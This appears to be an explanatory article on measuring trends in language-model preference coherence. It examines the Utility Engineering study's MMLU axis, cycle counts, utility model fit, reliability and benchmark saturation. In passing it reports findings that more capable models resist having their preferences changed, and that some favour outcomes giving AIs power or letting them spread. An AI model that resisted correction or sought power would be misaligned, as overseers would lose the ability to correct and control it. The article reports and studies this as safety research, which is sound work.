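# Choosing the capability measure for trends in language-model preference coherence

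## What a coherence trend is and what capability can mean

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation. If asked whether it would rather receive a kayak or a horse, it will usually name one. Researchers now put thousands of such questions to a single model and check whether one ranking of all the options could account for its answers. The model's preference coherence is the extent to which its answers fit one ranking. Several groups report that preference coherence is higher in more capable models. A coherence trend is a relation, across models, between a measure of preference coherence and a measure of capability.

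Interest in these trends comes largely from AI safety. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the risk from an AI system depends on its goals and values as well as its abilities. Decision theorists treat choices that fit one ranking as the starting point for ascribing goals to anything. Incoherence also matters because a system that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x will pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up with what it started with, but less money.

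Claiming that coherence rises with capability requires a way to rank models by capability. The capability axis is the measure used for this ranking, plotted on the horizontal axis. Researchers have used model size, training compute, the score on a single test, and overall standing across many tests. These measures rank models differently.

### The forced-choice question

The basic instrument is a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues show a model two short descriptions, marked Option A and Option B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. They tell it to answer with the letter alone, which leaves no option for "neither" or "it depends". The descriptions range from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% decline in global poverty.

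A single answer is weak evidence of a model's preference, because the model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At the usual value of 1, the model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers ask it repeatedly. In the conference version of their study, Mazeika and colleagues ask each question 20 times, ten with the kayak as Option A and ten with it as Option B. The share of the 20 answers that favour the kayak is its win rate against the other option.

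The swap deals with position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its place or letter. Suppose a model always answers "A". If the horse were always listed first, it would win all 20 times, and the model would seem to strongly prefer horses. When the order is swapped halfway through, each option wins ten times, and the win rate of 0.5 looks like indifference.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead put the options in random order on each trial and estimate position bias separately when they fit scores to the options. But they count circular choices from the raw answers, so a strong position bias can add to the count. They also have the model start on whichever task it picks, so that its choice has a consequence.

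### Cycles and fitted scores

Suppose we ask a model to choose between pairs of four outcomes: global poverty falls by 10%, you receive a horse, you receive a kayak, and you receive a coffee mug. We ask about each of the six pairs 20 times. The model picks the fall in poverty over the horse 18 times, and over the kayak and the mug 19 times each. It picks the horse over the kayak 14 times, the kayak over the mug 14 times, and the mug over the horse 11 times.

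To look for circles, one first turns win rates into preferences. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) gives an algorithm that counts x as preferred to y when x's win rate against y is at least one half. Four outcomes make four groups of three. The three groups that include the fall in poverty contain no circle, because it beats both other options. In the fourth group, the horse beats the kayak, the kayak beats the mug and the mug beats the horse. The cycle probability, the chance that three options drawn at random form a circle, is therefore one in four.

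*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker way to count circles, taken from work by the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith on the reliability of judges. In any group of three that is not circular, exactly one option beats both of the others. So we can count the pairs of options that each option beats, add up these counts, and subtract the total from the number of groups. The fall in poverty beats three options, which make three pairs. Each of the others beats only one option, so it adds no pairs. Subtracting three from the four groups leaves one circle, out of a maximum of two.

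Coin flips would also give one in four on average, because three comparisons can come out in eight ways and two of those are circular. The model's choices about poverty in the example are clearly not random, but four options are too few for the measure to be very informative. *Utility Engineering* uses 500 outcomes, which form about 20.7 million groups of three, and researchers estimate the cycle probability from a random sample of those groups.

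Because of sampling noise, a cycle probability also depends in part on how often the researcher asks and on how many of the options lie close together in the model's ranking. The circle in the example depends on the mug's 11 wins out of 20 against the horse, and there would be no circle if two of those 11 answers had gone the other way. A fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in about 41% of runs of 20 flips.

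Utility model fit starts from the opposite end. It assumes that a ranking exists, gives every option a score, and asks how well the scores predict the choices. The usual version is the Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the worth of an option x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², as if the model's valuation wobbled a little each time. The option with the higher draw wins. How often x wins depends on d, the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws:

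$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d)$$

Here P(x ≻ y) is the probability of choosing x over y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which maps 0 to 0.50, 1 to 0.84 and 2 to 0.98. Fitting the model adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed win rates.

For the four outcomes, hold every variance at one half, so that the square root equals 1. Scores of 1.6 for the fall in poverty, 0.3 for the horse, 0.1 for the kayak and 0 for the mug then come fairly close:

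| Pair | Win rate of the first option | Probability from the scores | Same side of one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty falls / horse | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| Poverty falls / kayak | 0.95 | 0.93 | yes |
| Poverty falls / mug | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes |
| Horse / kayak | 0.70 | 0.58 | yes |
| Kayak / mug | 0.70 | 0.54 | yes |
| Horse / mug | 0.45 | 0.62 | no |

A prediction counts as correct when it falls on the same side of one half as the win rate. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same rule. Here, five of the six predictions are correct, a fit of 83%. No other scores could do better, because scores always produce a ranking, and any ranking must contradict at least one preference in the circle. Coin flips would be correct about 50% of the time.

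In practice the test is stricter, because Mazeika and colleagues compute accuracy on pairs they kept out of the fitting. Accuracy on the fitted pairs would be inflated. With four options, for example, the model has eight adjustable numbers (four means and four variances) to match only six win rates. They also ask about only some of the pairs, by default roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 for 500 outcomes, and the procedure favours pairs whose current scores are close.

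Cycles usually fall as fit rises, but a poor fit can have more than one cause. Circular choices may be noise, but a model that compared some pairs by price and others by novelty could make them reliably. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that researchers who fit a single set of scores treat circular choices as noise around one ranking.

Neither measure needs an outside judgement of which responses are right. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sees this as the attraction of coherence tests in general, since a researcher can run them on a model's responses alone. He adds that coherence does not restrict the objective that the choices serve. A model that chose the coffee mug over the fall in poverty 20 times out of 20, and ranked everything else consistently with that choice, would score as perfectly coherent.

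### From one model to a trend

The procedure described so far applies to a single model. To look for a trend, a researcher repeats it on perhaps twenty models and plots one point for each, with capability on the horizontal axis and coherence on the vertical axis. Each point summarizes thousands of answers, but the number of models, not the number of answers, limits what the plot can show about models in general.

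Two numbers commonly summarise the plot. Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman's correlation, written ρ, is the same calculation on ranks, where the least capable model gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on, and coherence is ranked the same way. It measures how consistently the two orderings agree, whatever the shape of the curve. A negative correlation with cycle probability and a positive one with utility model fit both mean that coherence rises with capability.

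The choice between Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ matters more for some axes than others. Training compute spans many powers of ten, so using a logarithmic scale can change r a great deal. It doesn't change ρ, which depends only on the order of the models. But this also means ρ treats a tiny gap between neighbouring models the same as a huge one.

Researchers also fit a least-squares line, the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope has units, such as percentage points of fit per percentage point of test accuracy, so it cannot be compared directly with a slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Correlations have no units and can be compared, but an estimate from twenty models is rough. Under the standard approximation, an observed r of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.87. This range assumes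 that the twenty models are independent, but models from one developer often share data and training methods.

### Four capability axes

Parameter count is the number of values in a model that training adjusts. Developers often include it in the names of openly released models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 8 billion parameters. The count describes what went into the model and doesn't measure how well it performs.

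Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is also an input, but a broader one, because it grows with both model size and the amount of training text. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore differ widely in training compute.

Accuracy on one benchmark is the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test. MMLU, the most important test in this literature, was published in 2020 and has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy is an output measure because it describes what the finished model does, regardless of what it took to build.

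A composite score combines results from many benchmarks into one number. One example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Wang and colleagues use. Another is the principal-component capability score, which is a model's position on the direction along which a table of benchmark scores varies most. Composite scores are also outputs, and they depend less on the quirks of any one test.

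### Which question each axis can answer

Someone who wants to know how coherence will change as developers build bigger models and spend more on training should plot it against one of those inputs, parameter count or training compute. Test scores are not a substitute, because developers can raise a score at a fixed model size with better data or more training after the main run. Authors sometimes obscure this difference by labeling a plot of test scores "scale", as Mazeika and colleagues do with MMLU.

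The question of whether models that do better on tests also choose more coherently is about outputs, so a benchmark or composite score is the right measure of capability. The question is useful even without a theory of why the two are related. For example, a regulator who has a new model's test results but no access to its training records might want to guess how coherent its choices are.

No choice of capability measure can settle the causal claim that capability makes models coherent. Models that differ in size or score usually also differ in release date, developer, training data and instruction tuning, and any of these could raise coherence independently of capability. Better evidence would come from changing one model's training and measuring its preferences before and after, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does with added documents, though it would be hard to design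 an intervention that raised capability and changed nothing else.

### Measurement error and reliability

Even the right axis can give a misleading correlation if it measures capability badly. A benchmark score is a true value plus an error from the particular questions on the test, the wording of the prompt, and chance in the model's answers. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores across models that reflects real differences. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring every model twice, with errors that are independent between the two rounds, and correlating the results.

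Charles Spearman worked out the effect on correlations in 1904. In the form that *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives, the observed correlation equals the true one times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the coherence measure is free of error, only the axis counts:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the axis}}$$

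Random errors in the capability measure are unrelated to coherence, so on average they don't change the covariance between the two. But they increase the spread of the capability scores, and the correlation formula divides by that spread, so the correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A true correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.72 at a reliability of 0.81, and 0.56 at a reliability of 0.49. The slope of the fitted line shrinks more because it is multiplied by the reliability itself, so at 0.49 the line loses about half its steepness.

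A benchmark's reliability depends on the models being tested as well as on the benchmark itself. Suppose a benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, its reliability is 225/229, or 0.98, and the error hardly matters. If their true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, its reliability falls to 0.50, and a true correlation of 0.80 would be measured as 0.57.

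Correcting for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability is risky with small samples and noisy tests. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulates this correction for psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and gets corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

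The rule also assumes that errors in the capability measure are unrelated to errors in the coherence measure. If the same quirk of a model, such as a habit of picking the first option, affects both measures, the errors no longer cancel, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

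## The 2025 Utility Engineering study and its MMLU axis

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, posted *Utility Engineering* as a preprint in February 2025. They presented a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and still report in its abstract that coherence "emerges with scale". In both versions, though, the coherence plots behind that statement have MMLU accuracy on the horizontal axis. Neither version plots a coherence measure against parameter count or training compute.

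### How the researchers measured preferences

The 500 outcomes range from trivial to enormous. In some, the model receives $10 or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, an asteroid devastates the Earth or Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AIs. This range makes many comparisons easy. A model that understands both sentences will probably prefer $10 to an asteroid impact every time, so the experiment partly measures reading comprehension.

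Asking about every pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of the pairs, which they choose in rounds. They first pair each outcome with two others at random, which gives 500 pairs, and fit a first set of scores. In each later round they add up to 500 new pairs, favouring pairs whose outcomes have close scores and few comparisons so far, and refit the scores. They end up with 8,965 pairs and about 180,000 answers per model.

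In the conference version, the researchers say they drew the held-out test pairs at random, without favouring close calls. A utility model fit of 92% therefore applies to ordinary pairs from the list, and would probably be lower for close calls.

The researchers also checked how much the fitted scores depend on details of the method. Scores obtained at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, and scores changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or placed the question after a long software-engineering task. But they ran these checks on only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI. A trend across models depends just as much on the weak models at the low end of the axis, which might be far more sensitive to wording or temperature.

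### Results against MMLU accuracy

Besides cycle probability and utility model fit, Mazeika and colleagues report average confidence. For each pair, confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. They take high confidence as a sign that a model has a preference about most pairs. Four further measures test whether the fitted scores behave as the utilities of a rational agent should. The table gives each measure's correlation with MMLU accuracy.

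| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.873 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
| Cycle probability (logarithm) | −0.787 | −0.91 to −0.55 |
| Utility model fit | 0.756 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| Expected-utility error, odds stated | −0.874 | −0.95 to −0.72 |
| Expected-utility error, odds not stated | −0.676 | −0.85 to −0.37 |
| Utility maximisation | 0.873 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
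| Instrumentality error | −0.556 | −0.79 to −0.19 |

The researchers report the correlations without ranges and don't specify whether they are Pearson's or Spearman's. The ranges in the last column come from the standard approximation for Pearson's r and assume that each plot contains 23 independent models. All seven correlations have the sign expected if coherence rises with MMLU accuracy, and none of the ranges includes zero. Utility model fit, which the researchers chose for their headline plot, has the weakest correlation of the three basic coherence measures. A linear fit on MMLU accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variance in utility model fit.

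The expected-utility tests use lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility would give the lottery a utility of 0.5, so a utility of 0.8 counts as an error of 0.3. In the harder version of the test, the model has to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win.

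To measure utility maximisation, the researchers ask open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They count how often the answer is the option with the highest fitted score. The strongest models give that answer more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. But a model that lacks information about the museum's collection may name a painting that isn't among the options. The measure may therefore reflect general knowledge as well as consistency, and general knowledge is much of what MMLU tests.

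Instrumentality means valuing something for what it leads to. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. The researchers check whether a model's scores for working and not working fit its scores for the results. As a control, they repeat the test with absurd odds that make promotion less likely if Bob works hard. The error in the fit is then much larger, and its correlation with MMLU accuracy is only 0.134, opposite in sign to the correlation under realistic odds. This shows that models with high MMLU scores don't simply fit any pattern better.

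MMLU accuracy correlates only weakly with some features of the models' preferences. The correlation is 0.12 with how strongly a model favours outcomes that give it power without coercion, and 0.198 with how strongly it favours outcomes in which AIs like itself spread. So the correlations in the table don't arise simply because MMLU accuracy tracks everything in the data.

The study's strongest correlation, −0.976, needs more caution. It is between MMLU accuracy and how much utilities differ among models with similar accuracy. For each model, the researchers take the four others nearest to it in MMLU accuracy and compute how widely the five models' utilities vary. Neighbouring points on the plot therefore share many of the same models, which smooths the curve and tends to push the correlation towards −1. The measure on the vertical axis also depends on MMLU accuracy, the horizontal axis, because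 MMLU accuracy determines which models are grouped together.

### The random baseline and the cycle figures

In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues add a comparison with a simulated model that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip. Its average confidence is 58.7%, not 50%, because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. Its utility model fit is 50.3%. GPT-4o has an average confidence of 90.3% and a fit of 92.0%, so its choices are not random.

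Utility Engineering reports that cycle probability falls below 1% for the largest models, but this doesn't hold for the strongest models in general. GPT-4o has the highest MMLU accuracy of the 21 models that the paper ranks in another chart, yet its reported log cycle probability is −1.61, or about 2.5% on the cycle plot's base-10 scale. The lowest mark on that plot's vertical axis is −2, or 1%, and a few models may fall just below it.

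The coin-flip model has a log cycle probability of −0.484, or about 33%. Coin flips should give about 25%, and no complete set of strict preferences over 500 outcomes can have more than about a quarter of its trios form cycles. The higher figure may come from counting ties as preferences, since 20 coin flips split ten and ten about 18% of the time. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the procedure, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the preprint and limitations in the conference version. The rule for ties matters most for models with strong position bias, because a model that always answers "A" ties on every pair.

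If the researchers used the same rule for all models, the direction of the trend is probably reliable. The cycle probabilities themselves are less certain, so comparing them with those from other studies would be risky.

### How the measures overlap

The seven correlations overlap as evidence because they come from the same models, use the same axis, and mostly depend on the same fitted scores. Noise in a model's answers also affects several measures at once. If a model picks one option 60% of the time, a sample of 20 answers will favour the other option about 13% of the time and split evenly about 12% of the time. If it picks the option 90% of the time, both outcomes almost never happen. So a more decisive model will tend to show fewer circular preferences and a better fit, even if its underlying ranking is no more orderly.

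A simple calculation shows how closely fit and cycles are related. Suppose a model has a true ranking of x over y over z, and the majority of its answers on each pair agrees with that ranking with probability q, independently of the other pairs. A circle forms if only the comparison of x with z goes wrong, or if only that comparison goes right:

$$P(\text{circle}) = q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

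At q = 0.5 the result is 25%, the same as for coin flips. At q = 0.7 it is 21%, and at q = 0.92, GPT-4o's utility model fit, it is 7.4%. GPT-4o's reported 2.5% is lower, as expected if its errors fall mostly on close pairs and its comparison of x with z is seldom wrong. Either way, both measures improve as the answers become less noisy.

The seven results therefore support the broad finding that models with higher MMLU accuracy answer preference questions more steadily and more in line with a single set of scores. The expected-utility and instrumentality tests check for more than the basic measures do, because steady answers alone would not make a lottery's score match the scores of its prizes.

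### Which models are in the plots

Mazeika and colleagues describe their sample as 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. Their appendix lists 33 models used for "most experiments". Five are proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) and 28 are open: 14 Qwen models from Alibaba, 9 Llama models from Meta, 3 Gemma models from Google and 2 OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers don't explain the difference between 18 and 28, and the conference version has the same two counts.

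The best clue to which models are in the main plots is a chart of how similar the models' utilities are, which lists the models in order of MMLU accuracy. It contains 21 models, of which exactly 18 are open (8 Llama, 7 Qwen2.5 and 3 Gemma 2) and three are OpenAI's. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 would give the 23 models of the set-up, so the main plots probably show these 23. The ten open models missing from the chart are Llama 2 70B, both OLMo models and all seven models of the older Qwen1.5 series.

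This is only an inference, because the scatter plots don't name their points. The sample also changes between analyses. For a plot of how models discount future rewards, the researchers leave out models whose answers don't produce a consistent discount curve. That is reasonable for studying the shape of the curves, but it removes incoherent models from the plot.

If the inference is right, all the open models in the main plots come from three developers, so the 23 models are far from independent. If they carried only as much information as ten independent models, the range for the correlation between MMLU accuracy and utility model fit would widen to between 0.24 and 0.94. The trend would still be positive, but its strength would be very uncertain.

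### Scale, size and capability

Mazeika and colleagues describe the MMLU axis sometimes as scale or size and sometimes as capability. Their plot of utility model fit is titled "Coherent Preferences Emerge With Scale". In the main text, they describe the confidence plot as a finding about "larger models", but in its caption they refer to models that "increase in capability". They write that models become less willing to have their preferences changed "as model size increases", although they plot this willingness against MMLU accuracy too. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, the main text describes preferences that become more structured "as models scale", but the figure caption describes the same change as models become more accurate on MMLU.

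The plots directly support a claim about MMLU accuracy. They also support a claim about capability, to the extent that a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge can represent general capability. A claim about size needs the further premise that larger models score higher on MMLU.

The similarity chart lets readers check that premise for the 18 open models. The Spearman correlation between their MMLU order and the parameter counts in their names is about 0.89, so the two axes order this sample similarly. The main exceptions are Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, both from 2023, which rank below two much smaller 2024 models on MMLU, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

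Even so close a match leaves plenty of room for the trend to change. Suppose utility model fit has a correlation of a with MMLU accuracy, and MMLU accuracy has a correlation of b with size. If all the correlations are of the same kind and cover the same models, the correlation between fit and size must lie in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With a = 0.756 and b = 0.89, the range is about 0.37 to 0.97. So such a sample almost certainly has a trend with size, but that trend could be stronger than the one with MMLU accuracy or much weaker.

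The Llama 2 models could help separate the two explanations. Llama 2 13B should be more coherent than Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about a ninth as many parameters, if coherence depends on size, and less coherent if coherence goes with whatever raises MMLU scores. The points on the plots aren't labeled with model names, so readers can't tell from them which prediction holds.

Utility Engineering makes one comparison by model size. It trains linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, on three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy rises from near chance for the smallest model to close to that of the ordinary fitted scores for the largest. But the comparison covers only three models, each from a different release (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), and a larger model gives a probe more internal values to work with. The result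 also measures how well a probe can read utilities from inside a model, not how coherent the model's choices are.

Phrases such as "as LLMs grow" can also mislead, because the researchers compared finished models and did not follow any model as it grew. A correlation does not show that coherence "emerges" in the sense of appearing suddenly at some level of capability, since a steady rise could produce the same coefficient.

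### Why MMLU was a sensible choice

Mazeika and colleagues don't explain in either version why they chose MMLU. Two of them, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, had helped create it, but there were also good practical reasons to use it in early 2025.

MMLU's most important advantage was coverage: scores were available for both proprietary and open models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had not published the parameter counts or training compute of the five proprietary models, so to use either measure, the researchers would have had to drop these models or rely on outside estimates. Dropping them would have removed GPT-4o, the top model in the study's MMLU ordering, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

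MMLU also puts old and new models on one scale. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are about equal in parameter count, but they are eight positions apart in the MMLU ranking of the 18 open models. The axis should capture that difference if the question is whether better models are more coherent.

The sample also covers a wide range of scores, as the MMLU axis is marked from 50% to 90%. If scores were spread evenly over that range, an error of 2 points per model would give a reliability of 0.97 and reduce the correlation by less than 2%.

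The researchers don't give the source of the scores, so the size of the error is unknown. Developers run MMLU differently, for instance with or without worked examples in the prompt, which can change a score by several points. They also often publish the score of a base model, before it is trained to be a chat assistant, but the researchers put the preference questions to chat models. Scores the researchers measured themselves under the same conditions would be more comparable than scores collected from developers' reports.

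Such errors matter most among the strongest models, whose scores by early 2025 were within a few points of one another and close to the test's ceiling.

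## MMLU near its ceiling

MMLU left models plenty of room to improve when it appeared. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found that the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. Guessing gives 25%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using top human candidates' scores on the underlying exams and educated guesses where those scores were missing. They expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

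### From 44% to about 92%

Models passed that expert estimate in a little over three years. DeepMind reported 60.0% for Gopher in December 2021, and OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra when the model worked through each question 32 times. It scored 83.7% with the usual five worked examples and a single answer.

By July 2024, three developers had published almost identical MMLU scores: 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 88.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That month is a reasonable date for when MMLU stopped separating the leading general-purpose models. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, reached about 92% that September, leaving later models only a few points of possible improvement. Mazeika and colleagues include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in their model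 list. If they used the developers' figures, these three models have almost the same horizontal position in every plot, however much their coherence differs.

Frontier developers have since stopped publishing the score. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected reported results in August 2026 and found no MMLU figure for any of the four frontier models they included: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The Indian model Sarvam-105B has a reported score of 90.6%. Anyone who wants to put the newest models on an MMLU axis would have to run the test on them.

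Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet observed. Their test starts from the standard error of an accuracy s on n questions:

$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an 88% score on MMLU's 14,079 test questions is less than 0.3 points, so a two-point gap between models would be clear. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root by default, to stop very large tests from dominating their results. MMLU then counts as having about 119 questions, and the standard error rises to 3 points.

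The researchers' saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, depends heavily on whether it uses the square root of the number of questions or the full number. For five leading models with MMLU scores between 87% and 89%, the index would be about 0.80 with the square root and practically zero with the full number. Across their 60 benchmarks, the researchers report that switching to the full number barely changes the ranking by saturation (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation categories. MMLU has enough questions to separate models two points apart, so the case against using it near its ceiling has to rest on faulty questions and on differences in how people run the test.

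### Faulty questions and the highest meaningful score

Many MMLU questions have no single right answer, or have the wrong answer in the answer key. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects (5,700 total). The experts judged first whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, then whether the answer key listed that option. They looked up the original source when they could.

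The researchers found faults in more than 9% of the questions they checked. After weighting for the different sizes of the subjects, they estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had one, mostly a wrong answer key or an unclear question. In some college chemistry questions, copying errors turned the end of the question into option A and removed the real option D.

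A model that answered every sound question correctly and every faulty one incorrectly would score 93.5%. If it got a quarter of the faulty ones right by chance, it would score 95.1%. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because models can often answer an unclear question as intended, or lower, because a correct answer is always marked wrong when the key is wrong. A score well above 95% would suggest that the model had learned the answer key, including its errors. Gema and colleagues already suspect some of this, because several models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones.

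Faulty questions mainly lower the ceiling and add little random error to the total score. If a model guessed on all of the roughly 900 faulty questions, luck would move its overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The effect can be much larger within a single subject. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to first once they removed the faulty questions, but the 16th place comes from a longer leaderboard, and in the later ranking of ten models it tied for first with three others. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers.

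### Noise and narrow range

Differences in testing method can change a score by much more than the gaps between leading models. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five worked examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none, and Gemini Ultra's two results were also about six points apart. The harness, the software that gives a model the questions and reads its answers, also matters. In Gema and colleagues' results for human sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 37% on all questions to 94% on the sound ones, while an older GPT-4 drops from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause changes that large only if most of the subject's questions were faulty, an even larger share than in virology. More likely, the two runs handled refusals or answer formats differently.

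If the true MMLU scores of a group of strong models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and differences in prompts and harnesses add independent error with the same standard deviation, the reliability of the measured scores is 0.5. A true correlation of −0.80 between capability and cycle probability would then appear as −0.57.

A study that includes only strong models will also find a weaker correlation, even if every score is exact. The trend line has the same slope and the points scatter around it as much as before, but the line now covers a shorter stretch, so the scatter accounts for more of the variation in coherence. Let r be the correlation over the full range of models, and u the standard deviation of capability in the narrow sample divided by that in the full one. The line's contribution to the variance in coherence shrinks from r² to u²r², while the scatter's contribution stays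 at 1 − r². The correlation in the narrow sample is therefore

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{u^2r^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

With 30% of the original spread, a correlation of −0.80 becomes about −0.37.

The formula assumes a linear relation, equal scatter at every level of capability, and models selected by capability alone. Real samples can violate all three assumptions. For example, if strong models scatter less around the line because their cycle probabilities are all close to zero, the correlation falls by less than the formula predicts. A researcher who tests only each developer's flagship may also be selecting for more elaborate post-training, which could itself affect coherence.

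The two problems need different remedies. Testing every model in the same way, or averaging over several prompts, reduces noise but doesn't widen the range of capability among them. A harder test can spread strong models' scores over more points, which makes the noise relatively smaller. But if the models really are similar in capability, only adding weaker ones will restore the range.

Both problems often occur together. Suppose true MMLU accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across all models and 1.5 points among the strong ones, and the measurement error is 1.5 points throughout. A true correlation of −0.80 across all models would then appear as about −0.77, and the correlation among the strong models would appear as about −0.26. In samples of ten strong models, the standard approximation puts most estimates between −0.77 and 0.44. Finding no coherence trend among ten frontier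 models would therefore be weak evidence that the trend had stopped.

### A ceiling can bend a trend or hide a fall

A ceiling also changes the shape of a trend, because equal improvements in capability add fewer and fewer points to the score. The table shows seven invented models, each one step more capable than the last. Their MMLU accuracy follows an S-shaped curve from 25%, the guessing rate, to a maximum of 93%. The last two columns show two possible patterns in utility model fit.

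| Capability step | MMLU accuracy | Fit if it keeps rising | Fit if it later falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 74.7% | 76% | 76% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 89.8% | 84% | 84% |
| 6 | 91.8% | 88% | 80% |
| 7 | 92.5% | 92% | 76% |

In the steady case, fit rises by 4 points from each model to the next. But when fit is plotted against MMLU accuracy, the slope is about 0.25 points per MMLU point between the first two models and about 5 between the last two. A reader could easily mistake the steep end of the curve for a sudden jump in coherence at about 90% accuracy.

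In the other case, fit falls over the last two models, losing half of its earlier gain. But the fifth, sixth and seventh models are less than 3 points apart on the MMLU axis, so the fall looks like ordinary scatter. The Pearson correlation between fit and MMLU accuracy is 0.93 if fit keeps rising and 0.88 if it falls, which is nearly the same. The correlations with capability itself would be 1.00 and 0.69.

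MMLU has the same weakness at the bottom of its range. Hendrycks and colleagues tested three smaller versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all close to guessing. On a test of everyday common sense, the GPT-3 models improved more steadily with size. Plotted against MMLU, any change in coherence among the three smaller models would have looked like noise.

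### Ceilings on the coherence measures

Coherence measures have limits too, since cycle probability cannot fall below zero and utility model fit cannot exceed 100%. A list like that of Mazeika and colleagues contains many easy comparisons, which bring strong models closer to these limits. For example, once a model always prefers $10 to an asteroid impact, a more capable model cannot do better on that pair.

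The number of trios also limits how small a nonzero cycle probability can be observed. Wang and colleagues, who dropped MMLU because it was saturated for many of their models, sort their 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and compare questions only within a group. Each group contains 120 trios, for a total of 2,400, so the lowest nonzero rate they can observe is 1 in 2,400, or about 0.04%.

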